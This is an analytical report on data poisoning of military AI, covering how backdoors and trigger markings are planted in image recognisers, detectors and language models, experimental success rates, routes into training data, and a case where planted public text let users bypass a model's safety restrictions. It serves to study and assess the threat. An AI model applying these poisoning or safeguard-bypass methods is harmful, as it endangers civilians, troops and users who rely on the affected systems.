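# Data poisoning threats to military AI systems

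## What data poisoning is and which military systems it could affect

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, so that the model makes errors that benefit the attacker. It matters to armed forces because they increasingly rely on such models to find targets, watch people, steer vehicles and sort intelligence. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military uses an AI system called Maven for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision aids.

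### A target recogniser and its data

Take a program that looks at overhead photographs and names the aircraft in them. Its developers start with many thousands of photographs, and people attach a label to each: "fighter jet", "passenger jet", "helicopter". Photographs and labels together make up the training data. During training the program guesses a label for each photograph, compares the guess with the label on file, and adjusts its internal numbers, which engineers call weights, so that later guesses come closer. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make the sum

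Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

as small as possible, where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's guess, and ℓ a penalty that grows with the error. Nothing in the sum refers to real aircraft. The model fits whatever pairs of photograph and label it receives, and anyone who controls some of the pairs has some control over the weights.

Developers hold back part of the collection from training as a test set, then count how often the model labels those photographs correctly. A good score is evidence that the model works on similar photographs, but much weaker evidence that it works on unusual ones, such as a photograph of an aircraft with an odd marking on its wing.

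Few developers train image-recognition models from scratch. ImageNet, the dominant public collection of high-resolution images, holds over 14 million hand-labelled pictures, and building anything similar is slow and expensive (Lohn 2021, *Poison in the Well*). Many developers therefore take a pretrained model, one that someone else has already trained, and adapt it to their own task with a smaller set of images. Military developers do this too. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, reportedly began with a commercial image-recognition algorithm readily available online (Afina and Mannsperger 2026, *Benchmark II*). A military image-recognition system can therefore inherit faults from data that nobody in the armed forces has seen.

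### What the attacker changes, and to what end

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding to the data a model learns from to change how the model behaves. An attacker can switch labels or insert invented examples. A subtler method, clean-label poisoning, keeps every label correct but slightly alters the images. Lohn describes a demonstration in which researchers made barely visible changes to pictures of frogs, and the model then mistook planes for frogs.

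The crudest aim is to make the recogniser less accurate overall, so its owners stop trusting it or have to retrain it. They have a fair chance of noticing the problem, because the recogniser's test scores would normally fall too.

An attacker may prefer to cause errors on one chosen class of object. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives the example of an image-recognition model for drones whose training data includes enemy vehicles labelled "civilian truck". The model then under-reports threats in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) feeds, though its overall accuracy can stay much the same.

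A backdoor is a still narrower effect, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be an object, a marking, a pattern or a phrase. An army that knew the trigger could wait until it needed the backdoor, then paint the trigger on anything it wanted the recogniser to classify as friendly.

### Neighbouring problems

Several other failures look like data poisoning from the outside.

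| Problem | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker alters or adds to the data the model learns from | Before or during training |
| Evasion attack | An attacker alters what a finished model sees, for instance with a patterned patch on an aircraft | In use |
| Prompt injection | An attacker hides instructions in text, images or sound that a language model processes | In use |
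| Weight tampering | An attacker edits the model's weights directly | During or after training |
| Honest error | People mislabel images, or the world changes and the data go out of date | At any stage, and nobody intends it |

Evasion attacks and backdoors are the easiest to confuse, because in the field both can consist of a marking on a vehicle. An evasion attacker has to use whatever weaknesses a model already has, while a poisoner chooses the weakness in advance but needs access to the training data. In a well-known experiment, researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a vision model read it as a speed-limit sign. They exploited a weakness left by ordinary training, and Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, treats attacks on stop signs as evasion. Hershkovitz cites the experiment to illustrate how a trigger can activate latent poisoning, but nobody had poisoned that model.

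Tampering with a model's weights can create the same backdoor as poisoning its training data. In one of Hershkovitz's examples, a compromised contractor edits a model so that it classifies any image containing a small symbol as "friendly". An inspector who checked the training data would find nothing wrong.

Sometimes intent is the only difference between poisoning and an honest error. Puscas describes a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that strays into a neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension because its vision system fails over a cluttered landscape, with no attacker involved. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that training data in which most combatants are men could lead a surveillance drone to mistake a civilian man for a combatant. Investigators who have no evidence beyond the mistake itself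 may be unable to tell whether sabotage or carelessness caused it.

### UNIDIR's classification

Puscas classified AI risks for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which wanted a basis for confidence-building measures between states. The classification first separates risks of the technology from risks to global security, such as miscalculation and escalation. The risks of the technology are unintended safety failures, cybersecurity attacks, and problems in how people work with machines. Outdated data and other unintentional errors count as safety failures.

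Cybersecurity attacks fall into three categories based on what they damage. Confidentiality attacks extract information about a model or its training data. Integrity attacks corrupt what the model learns or decides, and Puscas names data poisoning and evasion as their two main types. Availability attacks slow or stop the system, for example with inputs that use up its computing power.

UNIDIR's later paper, by Persi Paoli and colleagues, instead groups attacks by whether their purpose is to degrade performance, get at data, or get at the model. It places poisoning under degraded performance, which doesn't fit backdoors well because a backdoored model may perform well on every input that lacks the trigger. Sources also differ on the term "availability". Hershkovitz, like much of the technical literature, applies it to poisoning that aims at a general loss of accuracy, whereas Puscas counts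 all data poisoning as an attack on integrity.

### Three hard cases

Lohn imagines a low-level data collector, possibly working for a foreign intelligence agency, who renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". A model trained on such pictures will tend to mistake fighters for passenger jets. If the collector is hostile, this is data poisoning by any definition, because the collector changed the labels before training in order to make the model fail. But a tired labeller could produce the identical file by accident, so intent can't be proved from the data alone. Lohn adds that such a simple switch may be too easy to detect, which would favour subtler methods.

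Suppose an army disguises its vehicles, enemy drones photograph them, and the enemy later trains an image-recognition model on the photographs. Nobody has broken into a system, and the photographs accurately show what was there. This is still poisoning if the army intended the images to be used in training, because it deliberately added data to change the model. If the army only wanted to fool the drones that day, the disguise was camouflage (or evasion, if the cameras fed an already trained model), and any harm to later models is a by-product.

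Puscas describes a scenario close to the line between evasion and data poisoning, in which a rogue actor paints military insignia on civilian buses and a combat drone's software identifies them as targets. This is evasion, but the same footage could do further damage if someone trained a model on it. *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's thesis from the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, studies data poisoning alongside the altered inputs of evasion attacks as two ways of deceiving a machine, and a military planner would probably see them that way too. The deception can backfire if the enemy's analysts recognise the disguised vehicles and label them correctly, because training on those photographs then improves the recogniser's ability to identify them.

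The last case is a language model that answers an analyst's questions using documents it retrieves. An adversary can plant false documents in the sources it searches. It is more useful to leave these documents outside data poisoning because the remedies differ so much. Planted documents don't change the model's weights, so deleting them removes the fault, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until someone retrains or repairs it. Hershkovitz's definition does include them, since it covers "upstream knowledge repositories" as well as training data, and this has some merit because the analyst reads a false answer either way. But planted documents fit better under ordinary disinformation, or under prompt injection if they carry instructions to the model. They would become poisoning if the adversary meant them for a training set and a developer later gathered them into one.

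### What a corrupted model would do

Analysts mostly use hypothetical scenarios to describe the military effects of data poisoning. These scenarios illustrate possible failures but do not show how often they occur.

In target recognition, a corrupted model misses an object or misidentifies it. These models use data from drones, satellites and synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud because it builds images from radar echoes. Hershkovitz describes a satellite tool that labels any ship bearing a certain painted symbol as friendly, and a targeting system that, under particular conditions, classifies certain enemy radar signatures as weather noise. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge (2025), an Australian Department of Defence publication, gives the example of sonar models that can no longer distinguish friendly ships from hostile ones.

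Errors in the opposite direction could kill friendly forces or civilians. Saltini (2024) warns in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* of models that mistake friendly forces for hostile ones. In another of Puscas's scenarios, an intruder changes which categories in a dataset count as "enemy" and "non-enemy". An armed drone then reports civilian buses as military vehicles, and its remote operators, short of time and reassured by a high confidence score, approve the strike.

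Hershkovitz considers space-based sensing especially exposed because it is hard to check what is really there, and thinks a poisoned satellite classifier could run unchecked for months. This is plausible for objects in orbit but seems too strong for objects on the ground, which aircraft, other satellites or people nearby can often check.

An attacker could poison a model that monitors people to help someone avoid detection. Lohn reports a demonstration in which people fooled a face-recognition system by wearing a particular pair of eyeglasses, which served as the trigger. Hershkovitz imagines a secure site whose face-recognition model was trained on subtly altered photographs of an insider, who can then enter undetected. Poisoning could also cause a model that flags online radicalisation to mark posts from one ethnic or religious minority as "high-risk" while working normally for most of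 the population. The model's overall test score would barely change if few of the test cases came from that minority.

A corrupted navigation model might misread signs, miss obstacles or choose bad routes. Hershkovitz considers fleets that keep learning from their own sensors particularly exposed, because a few compromised vehicles could send back false records and bias the model that the whole fleet shares. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) raises the possibility that contaminated terrain data would lead intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) models to misinterpret a battlespace. Afina and Mannsperger point out that a drone that steers by a stored map keeps flying when the enemy jams its radio link. Its operator may then be unable to call it back if it goes wrong.

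Language models have reached military users quickly, largely from commercial developers. Anthropic's models were the first on classified US military networks, and the Pentagon has reportedly struggled to remove them from mission-critical systems since its dispute with the company (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). At the end of August 2026, the Department of War announced that it was adding ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its GenAI.mil platform (Cody, 2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*).

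A poisoned language model could give slanted answers on one subject and sound answers on everything else. In Hershkovitz's example, a foreign actor manipulates forum posts over many months, and a model that analysts build from those posts underestimates hostility in certain regions. Such an error is harder to catch than a misidentified aircraft because there is often no agreed answer to check it against. The Dutch defence organisation developed a model with no internet connection after tens of thousands of personnel had started using public tools. Isolation protects what staff type into the model, but it cannot remove anything the model has already learned from poisoned data.

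An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) claims that adversaries are already poisoning models that defence analysts rely on, but says it is unclear whether the US Department of Defense has encountered the problem in its own systems. Afina and Mannsperger observe that a false detection can spread through allied intelligence networks before anyone identifies it, and that an attack may be meant only to make commanders hesitate.

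### The argument that the threat is serious

The argument that data poisoning is a serious threat rests on five premises, not just on the damage a corrupted model could do. A backdoor attack requires all five to be true, but an attacker who wants the model to make errors on a whole class of objects uses no trigger and doesn't need the second.

1. A small amount of bad data can create a failure of the attacker's choosing, and the failure lasts into deployment, through any later training on clean data.
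2. The trigger works in field conditions: on a real vehicle, at the distances and angles and in the light and weather in which a real sensor sees it.
3. An adversary can get data into military training, either directly or by way of the public datasets, contractors and pretrained models on which military developers draw.
4. Doing so pays better than the adversary's other means, such as camouflage, jamming, an evasion attack or a conventional cyberattack.
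5. The failure escapes both the tests before deployment and the operators afterwards.

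## How poisoned data changes a model, and what experiments show

### Why a model learns a marker

Training adjusts a model only to reduce its total error, so the model tends to learn any visible feature that reliably appears with a label, whether that feature is a gun barrel or a splash of paint.

In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 military and 5,000 civilian vehicles, the shapes differ enough for a model to tell the two classes apart. An attacker flips the labels of 100 military vehicles chosen at random. The other 98% of the military examples still have the right label, and nothing visible distinguishes the mislabeled 2%. The model's best prediction for a military shape is therefore a 98% probability of "military". This is far above the 50% threshold, so the model's decision doesn't change for any vehicle.

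Now suppose the attacker leaves those labels alone and adds 100 military vehicles with a rare marking, such as a yellow triangle on the roof, and the label "civilian". A model can match all 10,100 labels by treating the triangle as a sign of a civilian vehicle, whereas ignoring the triangle would put it at odds with all 100 added labels. A model that learns to use the triangle still classifies every unmarked vehicle correctly, but it mistakes every military vehicle with a triangle for a civilian one.

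The size of the incentive is easy to calculate. A common choice for the penalty ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label on file. With random flips, the lowest total the model can reach from the vehicles' shapes is

4,900 × (−ln 0.98) + 100 × (−ln 0.02) ≈ 490

and no visible feature brings it lower. With the marked vehicles, a model that ignores the triangle faces almost the same total, about 492, but using the triangle takes it close to zero. So 100 bad labels, about 1% of the data, change no decisions in the first case and plant a backdoor in the second.

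The example assumes that the model can see the triangle, which might cover only a few pixels, and that no correctly labelled military vehicle has one. If another 100 correctly labelled military vehicles had triangles, the triangle would predict "civilian" only half the time. Large networks can also memorise individual pictures, so random flips do some harm in practice. A network might memorise the marked vehicles one by one without learning a general rule. Or it might learn something else the 100 vehicles share, such as the car park where they were photographed. The example also leaves out the effects of rain, distance and later training.

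The correctly labelled vehicles help the attacker. If the 100 marked vehicles were the only military shapes in the set, the model could just as well learn to label all military shapes as civilian. But the 5,000 unmarked vehicles also have military shapes and are labelled military, so only the triangle explains why the other 100 are labelled civilian.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of this kind in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to one corner of 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The patch then made the classifier read almost any test image of a 0 to 4 as a "7", but it worked on only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never carried the patch in training. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more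 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra volume of data did not cause the rise. By analogy, a marking that an attacker trained a model to misread on trucks might also work on missile launchers, and more correctly labelled pictures of unmarked trucks could make this likelier.

### Clean-label poisoning

Both attacks on the vehicle set need wrong labels, which a person could find by looking at the pictures. Clean-label poisoning doesn't need wrong labels. The classic example is the demonstration with frogs and planes that Lohn describes, usually known as "poison frogs".

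A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to choose a label. The attackers picked one picture of a plane that they wanted the model to misread. They then altered pictures of frogs very slightly to bring the frogs' features close to the plane's. Training on the altered pictures shifted the model's boundary between the two classes, so it classified the plane as a frog.

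This attack targets specific pictures that the attacker already has, and it needs no trigger. It works best when the attacker can calculate features with a close copy of the victim's network. An army rarely knows exactly which image of its vehicles an enemy sensor will record, so the method is more useful as a warning about the limits of label checks than as a way to hide a tank.

A clean-label backdoor would be more useful to an attacker, but Clarke and colleagues point out that if a picture of a civilian truck carries both a trigger and its correct label, the model can learn the label from the truck and ignore the trigger. Attackers have dealt with this by making the object harder to recognise in the poisoned pictures.

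### Satellite images and object detectors

The published experiments closest to military use concern overhead images and object detectors, which are models that find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and label it. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) poisoned classifiers of satellite and aerial scenes. Three later studies attacked detectors. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) changed only labels, and its trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The trigger was a blue square on traffic signs in *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) and a mug in *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026).

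For detectors, clean accuracy below means mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how accurately the model labels objects and draws boxes around them. The studies calculate it differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Data | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy (unpoisoned model) | Attack success rate | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dräger and colleagues | 2,100 aerial images | 30% | 93.8% (95.7%) | 88.8% | Digital |
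| Dräger and colleagues | 10,000 images from Google Earth | 30% | 93.6% (94.7%) | 97.6% | Digital |
| Zhao and colleagues | 118,287 everyday photographs | 1.5% | At most 0.9 points lower | About 99%; 95–98% as poses varied | Physical |
| Dunnett and colleagues, making signs disappear | Traffic signs | 50%, plus control of training | 53–57 (55–61) | 93–98% digital; 60–85% physical | Both |
| Liu and colleagues | About 118,000 everyday photographs | 30% or 70%, plus control of training | About 70 (72) | About 94% | Digital, from photographs of a real mug |

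The satellite figures are for one network, ResNet18, and one version of the trigger. Dräger and colleagues took the coarse pattern of light and dark from a composite image and blended it faintly across each poisoned image. This trigger is nearly invisible, but nobody could paint it on a roof. An attacker would have to edit the image between the satellite and the model, and someone with that access could erase the vehicle instead. The researchers also counted any wrong label as a success. The study shows that classifiers of overhead scenes can learn a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, but it used a poisoning rate that few attackers could achieve.

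The high success rates in the last two rows depend on more than bad data. Liu and colleagues assume a malicious supplier who trains the whole model. Dunnett and colleagues found data poisoning alone unreliable, so they added a training penalty for recognising a marked sign. When they only deleted the labels of marked signs from the training data, the detector designs DINO and Faster R-CNN missed 94% and 4% of digitally marked test signs, respectively. On photographs of real signs with the trigger attached, the figures were 70% and 0.5%. Raising the poisoning rate either didn't help or reduced accuracy on clean images. A clean-label method, which left all labels unchanged and put triggers in the background of training pictures, hid only 32–38% of objects in everyday photographs.

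Causing a wrong label was easier than making an object disappear, but the success rates for mislabeling can be misleading. An older attack that changed only data led Faster R-CNN to put the attacker's label on 94% of the real marked signs. In 99% of cases, the detector also reported the correct label for the same sign, so an operator would have seen both labels.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless made a detector miss people by changing only the labels on 1,779 training photographs. The finding that data poisoning is insufficient for detectors therefore seems too broad. Differences between the two experiments probably explain the conflicting results. An umbrella and its holder fill a large part of the picture, whereas the blue square in the other experiment was at most 24 pixels wide. The umbrella attack also targeted only one class, people, and its training pictures showed real umbrellas,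 whereas the other model was trained on pasted squares and had to recognize a painted one.

The umbrella method adds no pictures, so the trigger must already be common in the victim's data. Success levelled off only above a poisoning rate of 0.9%, which here means more than 1,000 photographs. A marking that already appears in 1% of an enemy's training images is hardly secret, and it would probably appear in the test images too.

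### Triggers in the field

Premise 2 requires the trigger to work on a real object in front of a real sensor, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide in one corner of the image. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size, but less than 10% of the time when they shrank the trigger to 10 pixels, much as distance would. In their main comparison, a conventional backdoor succeeded about 94% of the time with the trigger in its training position, but about 21% of the time on average across the image. They largely solved the problem of position by using a mug as the trigger and training with it at many sizes, angles and places, which raised the average to 91%. But they tested this by pasting pictures of the mug into other pictures, so those figures don't account for glare, blur or shadow.

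Dunnett and colleagues compared digital and physical versions of their own attack. Its success rate fell by 13 to 34 percentage points, depending on the detector, when they moved from digitally pasted squares to photographs of real marked signs. The attack still worked more than half the time, which would be often enough to interest an army.

Other evidence favours the attacker. Lohn reports a demonstration in which eyeglasses triggered a backdoor in face recognition. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports that one ordinary pair of reading glasses triggered a backdoor when worn by different people and seen from different camera angles, while a different pair had no effect.

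Zhao and colleagues ran the most thorough camera trial of the four image studies. They filmed nine videos with a phone, in light ranging from dim indoor to strong sun, with the person turning through a full circle and standing 1 to 17 metres away. In each of the six videos that held the pose steady, the success rate was about 96% or higher. The attack was less reliable in the other three, in which the umbrella moved about. In one, 11% of the frames that should not have triggered the backdoor did so on one detector, mostly because the umbrella was close to the limits of the pose the attackers had defined.

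Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suggest that someone could backdoor autonomous weapons to spare targets with particular markings. The test in which a person holding an umbrella went undetected is a fair small-scale model of that, but 17 metres is very close for a military sensor. In the smaller of the two satellite collections, each pixel covers 30 centimetres. Dunnett and colleagues discarded triggers narrower than 4 pixels, or 1.2 metres at that resolution, which is nearly half the width of a truck. Images from a low-flying drone are far more detailed, so premise 2 is more plausible for drones than for satellites.

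### Language models

The best-known result on language models is that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, while 100 were not. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of this text.

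The models learned a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Gibberish would disrupt an analyst's work but would not deceive anyone. In other tests, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. In the harmful-request tests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. These behaviours are all much simpler than slanting an assessment of an adversary's intentions, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

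Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. They told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

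They explain this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that reaches the new model is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (continuing lists) and to the trigger (the name). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to about 76%, while adding any amount of unrelated text leaves it at 3%. The formula doesn't explain why one of the two models tested learned the trait from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000.

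Clean data does not always have this effect. When the researchers replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. With fewer than about 500 poisoned lists, even 100,000 clean ones did not produce the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human ratings used to train a model did not create a general-purpose backdoor. A low poisoning rate does not guarantee safety, because the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the behaviour, the stage of training and the rest of the data.

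### From public datasets to military ones

All these experiments used public or purpose-made data. Military collections may be smaller, cover fewer kinds of object and include infrared or radar images, so the published success rates may not apply to them. Rates can differ widely even between public collections. When Dräger and colleagues tried an older trigger, a plain white square, on the same network, it succeeded 45% of the time on one set of overhead images and 94% on the other. On the traffic signs, success rates differed even more between detector designs. An attacker who can't see the victim's data or model would have trouble predicting how often an attack would succeed.

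The mechanism by which models learn backdoors is very general. Backdoors have appeared in models trained on digits, faces, street scenes, overhead images and text, and nothing about a military photograph would prevent one. The reading-glasses attack was designed for an attacker who knew neither the model nor its training data. A small dataset may also make an attack easier, because 30% of the smaller satellite training set is only 315 images.

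The largest gap in the evidence is on radar target recognition, for which few backdoor tests appear to have been published. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reviews radar experiments in its discussion of adversarial attacks, but they concern evasion of finished models. In one of them, altered radar images tended to fool other models more readily than altered optical images did. That is a reason to worry about radar models in general, but it provides little evidence about poisoning. A painted triangle would barely change a radar echo, so the trigger would have to be something like a metal reflector that works from many angles.

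### Survival through later training

The second half of premise 1, that the failure lasts through later clean training, has weaker support than the first half. Whether the failure lasts matters most for a developer who downloads a pretrained model and adapts it with trusted images.

Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test the longer training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they call the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors causing gibberish output survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors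 were more likely to survive in larger models, but they had not planted them during the first stage of training.

Some backdoors fade without any cleaning. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model instead of a small add-on, the German answers disappeared in most runs before training on the same poisoned mixture had ended.

Dunnett and colleagues retrained their poisoned detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, but in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40% of the marked signs. A developer who retrains a downloaded model on a handful of trusted images may therefore leave a backdoor in place. However, the attacker in these experiments controlled training, and a military developer might well adapt a model with thousands of images. It is still unknown whether a backdoor planted through data alone would survive that much retraining.

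## Whether an adversary could reach military training data, and would want to

Researchers who study data poisoning already have the training data, but an adversary has to reach it first. The routes to it differ in the access they require and the military systems they lead to.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Military systems it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The ability to publish or edit web content | Language models, and image models that start from public pictures |
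| Pretrained models | A job with the model's developer, or a public site that accepts uploads | Any system that a developer adapts from the model |
| Software libraries | A contributor's account, or a convincing imitation of the library | Any system whose developers install the library |
| Labelling contractors | Work as a labeller, probably alongside accomplices | Target recognition and surveillance models, if outsiders label the images |
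| Insiders | A recruited or aggrieved employee | Any system the employee works on, including classified ones |
| Network intrusion | A breach of the developer's or a contractor's network | Any system whose training data sits on that network |
| Staged scenes | No computer access, but the enemy must record the scene and train on it | Target recognition models that learn from battlefield images |

### Shared datasets, models and code

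An adversary's easiest route into training data is through material that anyone can edit or publish. Hershkovitz cites research showing that well-timed edits could corrupt up to 6–7% of the text in a Wikipedia snapshot, the periodic copy that AI developers download. Later corrections to the live page don't change that copy. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, so the amount of text required is no great obstacle.

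Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone who poisons public data can't be sure that it will survive the developer's filters, enter the training set or have the intended effect. This uncertainty matters more for target recognition than for language models. Commercial language models are trained on the public web and then supplied to military users, so poisoned web data could reach those users in few steps. But an army that wants a rival's drones to overlook its trucks may find that the rival's model isn't trained on any public dataset.

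Anyone who adapts a poisoned pretrained model can inherit its fault. Hershkovitz says that defence and intelligence agencies frequently adapt public models, so an attacker could affect a classified system without breaching a classified network. Buyers have few ways to check for poisoning. Lohn notes that a supplier could publish a clean dataset alongside a model trained on a poisoned one. Attackers can also imitate a trusted supplier, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration, which used a tampered language model whose name resembled that of a real one.

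More recent evidence on military suppliers covers exposure but includes no attacks. The number of US Department of Defense AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 in the year to August 2023, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to vet proprietary systems. Defense One (2024) reported a warning from Khlaaf, West and Whittaker of the AI Now Institute that adversaries could easily manipulate commercial models in military use. According to the Brennan Center, Maven analyses data from data brokers and social media as well as satellites and drones, but it isn't necessarily trained on data from these sources.

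Lohn's strongest evidence comes from ordinary software. Attackers altered the code of Juniper Networks' security products, and customers kept installing it for several years before the company noticed. A volunteer who took over Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, changed it to steal Bitcoin. In 2016 an undergraduate uploaded packages with names similar to those of popular ones, and the code reached 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts. States have used the same approach, including Russia in the SolarWinds intrusion and with the NotPetya malware.

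These cases suggest that attackers can reach military developers. None involved training data, though, and an attacker who can run code on a developer's computer could steal or delete the data instead of poisoning it. Lohn describes one flaw that would directly help a poisoner. Programs usually shrink pictures to a standard size before a model processes them, and some libraries did this so carelessly that a doctored photograph showed a university campus at full size and a triceratops once shrunk. A person checking the labels would see the campus, but the model would be trained on the triceratops. Developers can easily prevent this once they know to look for it.

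### Labellers, insiders and intruders

People who label images can poison a dataset without breaking into anything. Hershkovitz cites research that found 25–35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to be suspicious or unreliable, and infers that a coordinated 3–5% of labellers could significantly change a model. The comparison is loose because careless workers make scattered errors, which change few of a model's decisions, while saboteurs have to make the same error on the same kind of picture and receive enough of those pictures. Developers often combine several people's labels for each image, which helps against a lone saboteur but not against a group. Little public evidence shows who labels military images, so it is hard to say how exposed armed forces are.

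Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, considers a compromised engineer the surest means of poisoning an adversary's AI, though also the hardest and riskiest. Banerjee and Aarne give good reasons to think an insider would be effective. Most of the data developers use in later stages of training is private, so outsiders rarely reach it. An insider can study the filters and design poisoned data to pass them, and companies may check private data less strictly than material from the web. But the risk of prosecution deters insiders, and Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as only moderately likely.

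Conti argues that the movement of AI talent creates openings for such recruitment, and cites a claim that over 90% of Chinese students who earn AI doctorates in the United States stay there. This only weakly supports the argument, because graduates who stay aren't working in Chinese military laboratories.

A network intruder can alter data with much of an insider's precision. Military laboratories and large contractors defend against intrusion, so this route mostly suits states with strong hacking capabilities. A small subcontractor that stores or cleans training images may be an easier target than the laboratory that trains the model.

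### Scenes staged for enemy sensors

An army can also put misleading scenes in front of enemy cameras and wait for the enemy to train a model on the images. It decides how its own vehicles look, so it could influence a large share of the relevant images. But it doesn't control the labels, so the deception has to either fool the enemy's analysts or teach the model to rely on a feature that the army can later remove. A model that already recognises tanks by their shape is unlikely to learn to rely on such a feature.

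Premise 3 therefore seems sound for a capable state that concentrates on one supplier, and for almost anyone willing to influence commercial language models imprecisely. It is much weaker for an attacker who has no insider and wants to cause a specific fault in a closed target recogniser.

### Known cases

The known cases are civilian, and several are experiments. Hershkovitz's main examples include a 2018 study in which small changes to medical data misdirected a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and 2023 research on Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of web images. In a real incident in 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour by what they typed to it.

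The clearest case involving a major language model dates from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions, according to Banerjee and Aarne. That one person could do this alone supports the view that adversaries can reach training data through public sources. However, the attack loosened the model's restrictions generally, which is far from causing a precise fault in a military system.

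Hershkovitz also discusses the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that spreads manipulated content, including in several language editions of Wikipedia. The network comes closest to a state data-poisoning campaign, if its operators meant for developers to train models on the content.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned military model. Even the Breaking Defense opinion piece, which claims such attacks are already under way, doesn't identify one in the Pentagon's systems.

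This silence is weak evidence of safety. Armed forces classify their failures, a backdoor gives no sign until someone uses it, and investigators can mistake its effects for ordinary error. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that somebody has poisoned a military model at 20%, and thinks the public would learn of such an attack one time in ten. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

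The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against crude attacks, which more people would notice, than against hidden ones. But it doesn't support claims that hidden attacks are common, which still need evidence of their own.

### Whether poisoning would pay

Premise 4 is that an adversary able to reach the training data would prefer poisoning to its other options. The best evidence against this comes from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study by the research organisation RAND. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined US forces using AI to search camera images, radar data and intercepted signals for a valuable enemy vehicle, and asked whether the enemy could hide it. They tested evasion attacks on finished models, not data poisoning, so their results apply to poisoning only by inference.

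The experiment began with a simple classifier of everyday pictures that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack) cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, so the attack was only a little less effective without that knowledge.

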